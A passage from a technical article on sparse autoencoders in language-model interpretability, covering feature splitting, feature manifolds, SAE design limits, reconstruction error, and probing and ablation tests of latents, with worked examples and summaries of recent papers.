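| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

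The general latent came back in the largest SAE, but that SAE also had 128 active latents per input, while the two smaller ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the middle-sized one no longer lost the general latent. This suggests that too low an L0 caused most of the splitting here, and that extra width alone did not fix it.

They also found that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 32 times as wide. The threshold was again a cosine similarity of 0.7, which a latent can just pass even if it has split into narrower ones. For example, if the directions for pet and dog are orthogonal and equally strong, the direction for "pet and dog" has a similarity of 0.71 to the direction for pet. Matching latents by when they were active avoids this problem and still gave 60% and 66% for the two models. The larger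 SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added a longer tail of narrow ones, whereas adding k-means clusters only made the clusters smaller.

So splitting does seem to end for many common features, at least in these two models. But the roughly 2,900 persistent directions are about 2% of the largest dictionary, and the results don't show how much further the tail of rarer features extends. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most of the disputes about splitting began.

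## Structure that is neither a few sparse features nor a dense code

Some activations fit neither the sparse nor the dense explanation, and an artificial example shows that such activations can still pass most of the earlier tests for a sparse code.

### One angle in 100 dimensions

Suppose a network represents a single quantity, an angle $\theta$ that is equally likely to take any value around the circle. It uses 50 harmonics, which are pairs of cosines and sines that repeat once, twice, and so on up to 50 times per turn:

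$$x(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos 50\theta,\ \sin 50\theta\right)$$

The 100 coordinates are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and variance 1/100. The covariance is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and the participation ratio is exactly 100, as it is for a round Gaussian cloud. Yet $\theta$ alone determines the whole activation vector.

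Two activation vectors whose angles differ by $\delta$ have the dot product

$$x(\theta)\cdot x(\theta+\delta) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\cos k\delta$$

This is 1 when $\delta$ is zero, reaches zero at about 3.5 degrees, and then stays between about −0.23 and 0.12. Activations for clearly different angles are thus nearly orthogonal. An SAE can place its latents at evenly spaced points along the curve and activate only the nearest one:

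| Latents | Variance explained by one active latent | Cosine similarity of neighbouring latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | −0.02 |
| 200 | 93% | 0.63 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.90 |
| 3,200 | 99.97% | 0.998 |

By the earlier tests, this curve looks like an excellent sparse code. With 3,200 random directions, one active latent explains only about 12% of a round Gaussian cloud, so the curve scores well above the control data. Naming one latent out of 3,200 takes about 12 bits, whereas the best code for the Gaussian cloud would need about 590 bits for the same accuracy. Retraining can also mislead, because two runs with 200 evenly spaced latents could place them at different points, but every latent would still have a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

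The same activations look dense with a different dictionary, one whose latents point in both directions along each coordinate axis. Nearly every input then activates 100 of the 200 latents. Neither dictionary shows that there is only one variable.

The relations between neighbours are more informative. As the dictionary grows, the latents form a ring in which each is almost identical to the next, which separate features would not be expected to do. One can also run principal component analysis on only the inputs closest to a given input. These inputs vary along essentially one direction on the curve, but along as many directions as the whole data set in a Gaussian cloud. However, finding close neighbours in a 100-dimensional cloud would take an impractical number of inputs.

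### Curves in a language model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks for such structure in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as "They are {age} years old", and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token. Days of the week lay on a circle, years on a helix, and ages and temperatures along lines. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

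A curve in the activations could reflect the prompts without the network using it in its computation. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for one range of values to the average for the next, and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly and predictably. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations. The evidence is stronger if intermediate positions produce intermediate answers, such as "chilly" and "nice" between "cold" and "warm".

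These curves and surfaces take up only a few dimensions each, so none of them could flatten the geometry of a whole layer as the 50 harmonics do. Many of them together could. Bhalla and colleagues model each activation as a sum of points on a few feature manifolds out of a large stock:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds in use, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. Such a code is sparse in manifolds but not necessarily in directions. The usual sparse explanation is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

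### How many latents a manifold takes up

If latents can tile a manifold, a wide dictionary may contain far fewer features than latents even without feature splitting. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents were enough to represent the circle, but the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into narrower arcs, and levelled off only after dozens.

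They then modelled training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss is $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it has $n_i$ latents. At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however many there are, and the number of features covered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, ten times as many latents cover only 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

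Whether this happens in practice depends on the manifolds' shape. The error falls roughly as $n^{-2}$ in the harmonic example, and roughly as $n^{-2/D}$ for a $D$-dimensional manifold covered by tiles. By this estimate, a modest number of latents covers a curve well, so curves are harmless. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a manifold would need more than four dimensions to take up most of a dictionary.

Variation in strength may also prevent tiling. When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the origin between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a large negative offset to respond only to a narrow arc, and an offset that suits one distance is wrong for another. The result may not apply to TopK SAEs, which don't depend on offsets in this way. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents by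 tiling, because the frequencies of the true features and the shapes of their manifolds are unknown.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- *Capture* uses a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the manifold's subspace. The group is active for every position on the manifold, and only the latents' values change.
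- *Shattering* gives each region its own latent, so that latents hand over to one another along the manifold. The harmonic example with one active latent is of this kind.
- *Dilution* uses many overlapping latents. Several are active at each position, and no small group describes the whole manifold.

They tested this on artificial activations in 128 dimensions, built from 48 manifolds that included circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points on four of these manifolds. TopK SAEs with 512 latents shattered the manifolds at low $k$, captured them at intermediate $k$, and diluted them at high $k$, so the sparsity setting determines whether the same structure appears as local detectors or as shared axes.

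The best value of $k$ is less clear. The capture score peaked near $k=4$, but the groups of latents were easiest to recognise when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. The manifolds average about 2.6 dimensions each, so fully describing four of them takes about ten numbers, which fits the higher range better.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They reconstructed each known manifold from a limited number of latents, adding the most useful ones first. Explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Because the latents are non-negative, surrounding the origin takes at least one more latent than there are dimensions, for example three for a two-dimensional circle, but this accounts for only a small part of the excess. The SAEs had diluted the manifolds,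 spreading each one over more latents than it needed. On the years manifold, some latents tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

This may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs. Decoder directions matched poorly across SAE designs, but the latent values on a given manifold had a very similar overall arrangement. Unstable latents can therefore be different tilings of the same stable manifold, which is a third explanation for an unstable subspace, besides the sparse and dense ones.

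#### Finding the groups

Since no single latent represents the manifold, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if not. The model gives every pattern of active latents a log-probability, which is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

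The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how much latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, after controlling for all the other latents. Couplings within a group are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

In a small test with nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the groups cleanly, as did a simpler measure of how often two latents were active together. The cosine similarity of decoder directions did not separate them, because latents that cover distant parts of a manifold can point in unrelated directions. When applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method again found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text.

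The method is least reliable under dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix and latents that respond to several manifolds make the groups harder to separate. The Llama SAEs also show dilution, and Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround. Negative couplings also don't prove there is a manifold, because seven unrelated features for the days of the week would exclude one another just as strongly as seven tiles on a circle. Evidence for a circle has to come from the order of the latents, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, and from activations that fall between neighboring days.

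### What each design can find

The SAE's design also limits which structures it can represent cleanly. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these limits from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, it is made up of cone-shaped pieces, because the latent competes with the others to be among the $k$ largest.

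| Design | Arrangement of concepts that suits it | Can use more latents for complex concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | Concepts differ in direction and have equal numbers of dimensions | No |
| SpaDE | Concepts lie at a distance from one another | Yes |

Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE to avoid the limits of the other designs. Each latent has a reference point, and its value depends on the input's squared distance from that point. A function called sparsemax then makes the values non-negative, sets most of them to zero, and makes the rest sum to one.

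One test used clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others farther out. If one cluster lies behind another in the same direction, a flat boundary that includes the nearer one usually includes the farther one too. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders detected an outer cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score of 0.5 on an inner one (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). One would expect a score of 0.5 from a latent that is active on three equally common clusters. TopK was mediocre on both clusters, and SpaDE detected both perfectly.

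The other test, which bears more directly on sparsity, used five round Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. These data combine both explanations, because cluster membership is sparse but position within a 126-dimensional cluster is a dense code. If the clusters were equally common and an SAE used one latent per dimension, the average L0 would be about 48, which describes none of the clusters well. The distribution of L0 across inputs is therefore more informative than its average.

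SpaDE's success on these clusters doesn't show that it suits language models. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the standard designs explained at least 84%. Reference points suit inputs that contain one concept at a time, but when inputs combine several concepts, they need a separate entry for every combination, like the local code for coloured shapes.

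#### Choosing latents one at a time

Correlated and hierarchical features cause a different problem, because their directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for pets along $p$ and one for dogs along $(p+q)/\sqrt2$, where $p$ and $q$ are orthogonal unit vectors. An input with only the general pet feature is $p$. An encoder that computes dot products gives the pet latent a value of 1 and the dog latent 0.71. With $k=2$, both may be active, and the reconstruction is then $1.5p + 0.5q$, although the pet latent alone would have reconstructed the input exactly.

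Matching pursuit avoids this by choosing the best latent, subtracting its contribution, and comparing the remainder with the dictionary again. After it subtracts $p$, nothing is left to activate the dog latent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs built on this principle to learn dictionaries of hierarchical concepts. However, such an encoder can also exploit accidental overlaps, as seen in *SynthSAEBench*.

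### Two clusters and a thousand latents

A wide SAE can also use many latents on data that contains only one simple fact. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in 100 dimensions. A coin flip places each input in one of two round Gaussian clusters, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. The clusters overlap so little that the sign of the projection onto $\mu$ identifies the right one about 98% of the time. For a human reader, the ideal SAE would have two latents, one for each cluster.

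Makelov and colleagues calculated the lowest loss that such a two-latent SAE can reach under an L1 penalty. They also built SAEs with 1,000 latents by drawing directions at random from the data distribution and tuning only their scale. The random SAEs had a lower total loss at every penalty they compared, up to the point where the two-latent SAE was active on fewer than 2% of inputs. Because the construction doesn't depend on a training set, more data would not change the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents, many of those latents also stayed active.

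The variance is 5 along $\mu$ and 1 along each of the other 99 directions, for a total of 104. Two latents along $\pm\mu$ can explain at most 5/104 of it, or about 5%. The remaining 95% is a dense cloud that a wider SAE can partly fit. The participation ratio is about 87 out of a possible 100, so the variance is spread almost evenly across directions.

Unlike the harmonic curve, this case should fail the comparison with Gaussian control data, because a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would be about as easy to reconstruct. The two clusters are easy to find by other means, since the first principal component points along $\mu$ and a histogram of the projections onto it has two humps. The projections have an excess kurtosis of about −1.3, whereas a rare feature would make it positive, so a search for sparse directions is poorly suited to finding this direction.

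Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". In one attention head, SAEs split the simple fact of which name came first among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. SAEs trained with different random seeds and training sets learned more similar latents than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the result.

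### Latents that are active on many tokens

Even a sparse SAE usually has some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. These could be training artefacts, or they could represent quantities that nearly every token has, such as its position in the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found that dense latents tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions, and linked some of them to position, parts of speech and the confidence of the model's predictions.

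One would expect a quantity that can be positive or negative to produce an opposite pair of latents, one for each sign. One of the two is then active on almost every token, so ten such pairs would take up about ten of the 64 latents that a TopK SAE with $k=64$ can activate per token. The activations then have a small dense part and a sparse part, and L0 counts the latents from both.

Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and retrained the autoencoder. Far fewer dense latents appeared, which suggests that they come from particular directions in the activations. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in other directions.

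### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, may also contain other structure. Gao and colleagues' fits for very wide SAEs included a constant error that extra latents would not remove. They suggested that this error might come from a denser component, such as Gaussian noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used about 247,000 activations and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct.

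They fitted the best linear map from $x$ to $e$ and tested it on new tokens. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in typical cases. The squared length of the error was more predictable, at 70 to 95%. Shrinkage, in which the SAE makes every reconstruction too short, could not account for the result. Shrinkage alone would have given the predicted error a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, but the similarity was only about 0.5.

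Linear prediction shows whether an SAE's error has directions of its own, but little about whether those directions contain missing features or something else. If an SAE leaves out a subspace completely, a linear map can recover the whole error, whether the subspace holds sparse features or a dense cloud. If the missing part is independent of the rest and spread evenly over all dimensions, the map explains only a fraction of the error equal to the missing part's share of the total variance. For example, if an SAE for the crowded 3,200-feature code missed a random tenth of the features, a linear map would explain only about 10% of its error.

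When 200 latents tile the harmonic curve, less than a tenth of the error is linearly predictable, because the error depends on where an input lies between two latents. Tiled manifolds should therefore contribute mostly to the nonlinear part of the error.

#### Separating the explanations

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider, while the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error fell when L0 was higher. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one SAE. These left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained, and the latents for the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable than those for the nonlinear part.

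They then kept an SAE's dictionary but chose its latents with a stronger, step-by-step algorithm. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. The encoder's choice of latents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. The linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affected the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the error is not just noise that has no effect on the predictions.

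These results make more sense alongside what each explanation predicts:

| The remainder consists of | Wider dictionary, same L0 | Higher L0, same width | New SAE on the remainder, compared with Gaussian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | Falls | Changes little | Better |
| Known features that exceed the limit on L0 | Changes little | Falls, then levels off | Better |
| A dense code | Falls slowly | Falls gradually | About equal |
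| Tiled manifolds | Falls, with neighbouring latents increasingly alike | Falls | Better, with few dimensions among close neighbours |

The shrinking linear error is consistent, at least in part, with features the SAEs had not yet learned. A low-dimensional manifold is a poor explanation for the nonlinear error, because tiling the manifold more finely should have reduced that error, although with a many-dimensional manifold the error would shrink too slowly to notice. A dense code explains the nonlinear error better, but so does having more learned features active at once than the SAE's sparsity limit allows. Many of the SAEs had an L0 (average number of active features) of about 60, well below the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for Gemma-2-2b.

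Two more experiments would help distinguish a dense code from an L0 that was set too low. If the low L0 caused the nonlinear error, raising L0 well past 200 should make the error level off. An SAE explained 41% of the nonlinear error, and training another on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show whether an SAE can explain as much when there are no features to find.

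## Testing where a particular piece of information is held

Knowing that a code is sparse or dense as a whole doesn't tell us how it represents one particular fact, such as the colour red in Thorpe's local code. To find where a layer holds a fact, such as whether a noun is plural or a film review is positive, we need texts with known labels. We also need to check that the network uses what we find. The test has six steps:

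1. Divide the labelled texts into three sets, for choosing latents, training classifiers and testing them. Telltale words should be equally common under both labels.
2. Fit a linear probe on the full activation vector. Its accuracy on the test set is the reference level.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average values differ between the labels, and fit new probes on the best 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
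4. Repeat this with neurons and with principal components.
5. Plot accuracy against the number of latents, neurons or components.
6. Remove or change the chosen latents while the network runs, and measure the effect on its output.

### What the accuracy curve can show

As an idealised case, suppose the two labels are equally common and, within each label, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages for the two labels differ by $\delta$ in each of $m$ coordinates, the best linear probe on those coordinates is right with probability $\Phi(\delta\sqrt m/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a difference of 0.4 in each of 100 coordinates with a difference of 4 in a single coordinate.

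| Coordinates used | Difference spread over 100 | Difference in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 98% |
| 4 | 66% | 98% |
| 16 | 79% | 98% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |

Both columns could describe the same activations. In the first case, the difference between the averages is a vector of length $0.4\sqrt{100} = 4$, and if we rotate the axes so that one of them points along this vector, we get the second case. A linear probe is a single direction, so any property it can detect is concentrated in *some* direction. The curve shows whether a particular set of axes contains that direction or one close to it.

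If four latents do as well as the full probe, while neurons and principal components need hundreds, the SAE has found directions that the other axes lack. If latents do no better than neurons, the result is ambiguous, because the dictionary may be missing the right direction.

Choosing latents on separate data matters because there are so many latents to choose from. Suppose none of 16,384 latents is related to the label, so guesses based on any one of them are right half the time. On 200 texts, the most accurate latent will still give the right answer about 64% of the time by chance. Its accuracy on new texts would fall to 50%.

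#### Controlling false discoveries

Separate test data show whether a set of latents works as a whole, but not how many of its members contribute. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent an artificial twin. The twins have the same covariance as the real latents but no connection with the label beyond what the real latents already explain. A classifier with an L1 penalty then receives both, and each latent gets the score

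$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its twin. A latent that adds nothing is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of the scores above $t$ are false discoveries, and the method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

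Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept. Enkhbayar applied the method to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using 512 latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With $q=0.1$, it selected 129 latents, of which at most about 13 should be false discoveries on average.

The large number of latents suggests that sentiment is spread out in this dictionary, but the evidence is weaker than the formula implies. The guarantee assumes that the latents are Gaussian, which is a poor fit because their values are often exactly zero. The 512 candidates were also the most active of 32,768 latents, so a rarely active one, such as a latent for sarcastic praise, was unlikely to be included. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data.

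The method tests what a latent adds to all the others, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 75% of candidates it didn't select carry no relevant signal. If two latents carry exactly the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything, and the method has no basis for selecting either. Even a correct selection shows only that the latent is associated with the labels, because the procedure doesn't test whether Pythia uses it.

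### Probes on latents and probes on activations

The largest comparison with ordinary probes is less favourable to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty. On average, logistic regression on the original activations did better when data were scarce, when they were unbalanced and when they were mislabelled, the three conditions in which the researchers had expected latents to help most.

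*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that latents do worse because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't prove that latents must always do worse. Latents are a nonlinear function of the activation, so they can make a property easier to read with a weighted sum even as they lose information. For example, if two features share one dimension, with $h = x_1 - x_2$, no linear probe on $h$ can tell whether at least one feature is active, because the answer depends on the size of $h$ and not its sign. If the SAE has one latent for each sign, the sum of the two latents gives the answer.

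The average over 113 tasks also doesn't rule out that one latent represents some individual properties well. A deficit on a given task means that the chosen latents miss information that is linearly readable from the layer. That information could be in latents that the selection left out or in the reconstruction error. Adding more latents to the probe helps only in the first case, and a probe fitted on the reconstruction error can test for the second.

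Peng, Movva and colleagues reply more broadly that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Researchers who want to detect a concept, or steer a model towards it, have already specified the concept, and there are many good methods for doing either. They describe a second evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, in which four other methods detected concepts better than an SAE, including simply asking a language model. SAEs have done better when nobody knew the concept beforehand. Researchers have used them to find out which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and which concepts a language model represents while doing addition.

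This seems right, though incomplete. It suggests that a dense probe is the better way to measure how much a layer reveals about a known variable, while latents are useful for suggesting variables nobody had thought of and for breaking a probe's single direction into parts. A latent that suggests a new variable needs more checking than one chosen to match a known label, because its description is a guess.

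### When a concept looks more spread out than it is

Feature splitting can make a concept look spread out even when one direction would be enough to detect it. Suppose an SAE has divided "plural noun" into eight latents, each active on a different eighth of plural nouns and never on singular ones. On a balanced test, a probe that uses one latent correctly classifies an eighth of the plurals and all the singulars, for an accuracy of 56%. Using four latents raises accuracy to 75%, and using all eight raises it to 100%. Yet if the eight latents' directions share a plural component, that component alone might separate plural from singular nouns perfectly.

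Absorption produces a different pattern. If a general latent for American cities is active on 90% of them, and the other 10% are divided equally among ten latents for particular cities, the general latent alone gives 95% accuracy. Each of the ten city latents adds half a percentage point. Someone who saw only the curve might mistake the slow rise at the end for a dense remainder.

Listing the examples that activate each latent can help distinguish these cases from a concept that really is spread out. Fragments of a split concept activate on separate groups of examples, with few false positives. In a dense code, many latents have slightly different activations between the labels, but none is reliable on any group. Training a narrower SAE may also recover the undivided latent, though hedging makes that check less dependable.

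### When a concept looks more concentrated than it is

The opposite error is harder to spot because the curve looks ideal. A single latent may separate the classes well by activating on a word that usually accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues investigated this for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Step-by-step reasoning by a model often contains words like "wait", so a latent for "wait" can distinguish it from ordinary text without representing any reasoning.

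#### Why sparsity favours the word

Ma and colleagues describe an activation from a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed cue direction that all such texts share. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $n$ other directions, and stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The dictionary consists of exactly these $n+1$ directions, all orthogonal. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every coordinate and sets the smaller ones to zero. The theorem bounds how much of the varying part is left:

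$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{\text{varying}}\|^2 \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{2b}$$

For a fixed penalty, this falls exponentially as $n$ grows, because the same variation is divided into more and smaller coordinates.

For example, an activation might contain a cue of size 1 and a varying part of size 3 spread over 100 directions. The varying part then has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$ in each direction. The average squared length is $1 + 9 = 10$, so the cue accounts for a tenth of it. A code that keeps only coordinates with magnitude above a threshold just below 1 preserves the whole cue. A varying coordinate passes the threshold only if it is more than 3.3 standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in 1,200 cases, so only about 1% of the varying part's squared length remains. In total, the code keeps about a tenth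 of the activation's squared length, and nearly all of that is the cue.

Unlike this simple cut, the L1 penalty also shrinks the cue, and a threshold of 1 would remove it altogether. With a threshold of 0.5, the cue's latent has half its proper value, and the code keeps about 3% of the varying part. A TopK code loses less. With five active latents, it almost always includes the cue, and the other four hold roughly a quarter of the varying part. But those four change with almost every input, so none of them would look like a latent for reasoning.

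The theorem fixes the dictionary in advance, so it describes how a given SAE encodes an activation but not how training would change the directions. It also partly assumes its conclusion, because the code preserves the cue only for being stable and loses the rest, which varies. If reasoning had its own stable direction of the same size as the cue, the code would preserve it equally well. In the theorem's setup, the varying part averages zero, so even a dense linear probe would find only the cue. The theorem shows how a latent for a word can rank highest, but whether this happens in language models has to be tested empirically.

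#### Injecting words and searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used published SAEs for six language models, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They compared reasoning texts with ordinary web text and ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They took the top 100 latents in each combination as candidates. The candidates' average $d$ was between about 0.7 and 1.0 in the main experiments, a medium to large effect.

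They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each candidate into ordinary text. Between 45% (layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B) and 90% (two layers of the smaller Gemma-3-4B) of the candidates became measurably more active. These percentages include effects as weak as $d = 0.2$, and they are inflated because they use each candidate's strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

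For latents that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to generate counterexamples. It guessed what each latent detects, then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning texts, trying to keep the meaning but remove the activation. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many were active on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

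The injection results are good evidence that a large difference between two sets of texts isn't enough to identify what a latent represents. The search for counterexamples is harder to assess because its standard is so strict. A determined search might find a few failures in almost any detector, including one that mostly tracks reasoning. Running the same search on a dense probe for reasoning, and on latents whose meaning is uncontroversial, would show how much of the zero out of 248 result is due to the strictness of the test. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could still be distributed over many latents, or mixed with the cues in individual latents.

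They also tried steering with the three top candidates in Gemma-3-12B, adding each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three latents. The largest drop, 24 points, hardly fits the abstract's description of the effects as minimal. It also doesn't show that the latent is involved in reasoning, since pushing the activations that far in an unrelated direction might lower accuracy just as much.

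### Removing and editing latents

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but later layers may never use it. To test for use, researchers ablate a latent by setting it to zero, or edit it by giving it the value it has on a different input, and then let the network continue. The result can understate or overstate a latent's importance. If two latents carry the same information, removing one may have no effect even though the network uses both, so it helps to remove the chosen latents together as well as one at a time. If latents partly cancel one another, as around a dominant direction, removing one does more harm than its contribution to the signal would suggest.

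A more basic problem is that a latent can have the right direction but never be active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such latents in a toy network that had compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it, then presented the feature alone and checked whether the latent became active. In a good TopK SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, and removing the matching latent typically changed its feature more than 100 times as much as it changed the others. But two of the matching latents, both with similarities above 0.999, were never active when their feature was present.

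The network had stored these features in opposite pairs, like the two features at $+1$ and $-1$ in the smallest case of superposition. The SAE used one latent for each pair's shared axis. This latent matched both features by absolute cosine, but it was active for only one of them because latents can't be negative. Forcing the latent to a negative value did bring out the missing feature, so its direction could be used to edit that feature even though its activation couldn't detect it.

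A worse SAE, with 13 active latents instead of 4, had three inert matches among 18 recovered features, all for the same reason. Comparing signed cosines would have excluded all five cases. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for the worse SAE, up to 77% of recovered features. That figure comes from an earlier run and refers to 17 of all 22 matched pairs, only one of which passed the 0.90 threshold.

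In GPT-2, where the true features are unknown, Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight sentences that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven latents was never active on its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is enough reason to check whether a matching latent is active on its concept, which takes one pass through the encoder. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might represent something those concepts share, or the estimated directions might share an error because they came from so few sentences.

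### Grammatical number as a positive case

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a language model has to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) forward to the verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces this information through Pythia-70m and also examines the token embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites". To measure behaviour, it compares the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs. It uses many verbs because a latent that favours "is" over "are" might have more to do with tense or aspect than with number.

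They looked for latents whose values differed clearly between singular and plural sentences, then gave each latent in one sentence the value it had in the other. If $B$ is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of the effect is

$$\frac{B_{\text{after edit}} - B_{\text{before}}}{B_{\text{other sentence}} - B_{\text{before}}}$$

which is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the noun itself. The table gives the results for the strongest latent in each model's token embeddings, along with the number of latents that reached 0.2 in at least one direction.

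| Model | Sentence type | Latents above 0.2 | Strongest, plural to singular | Strongest, singular to plural |
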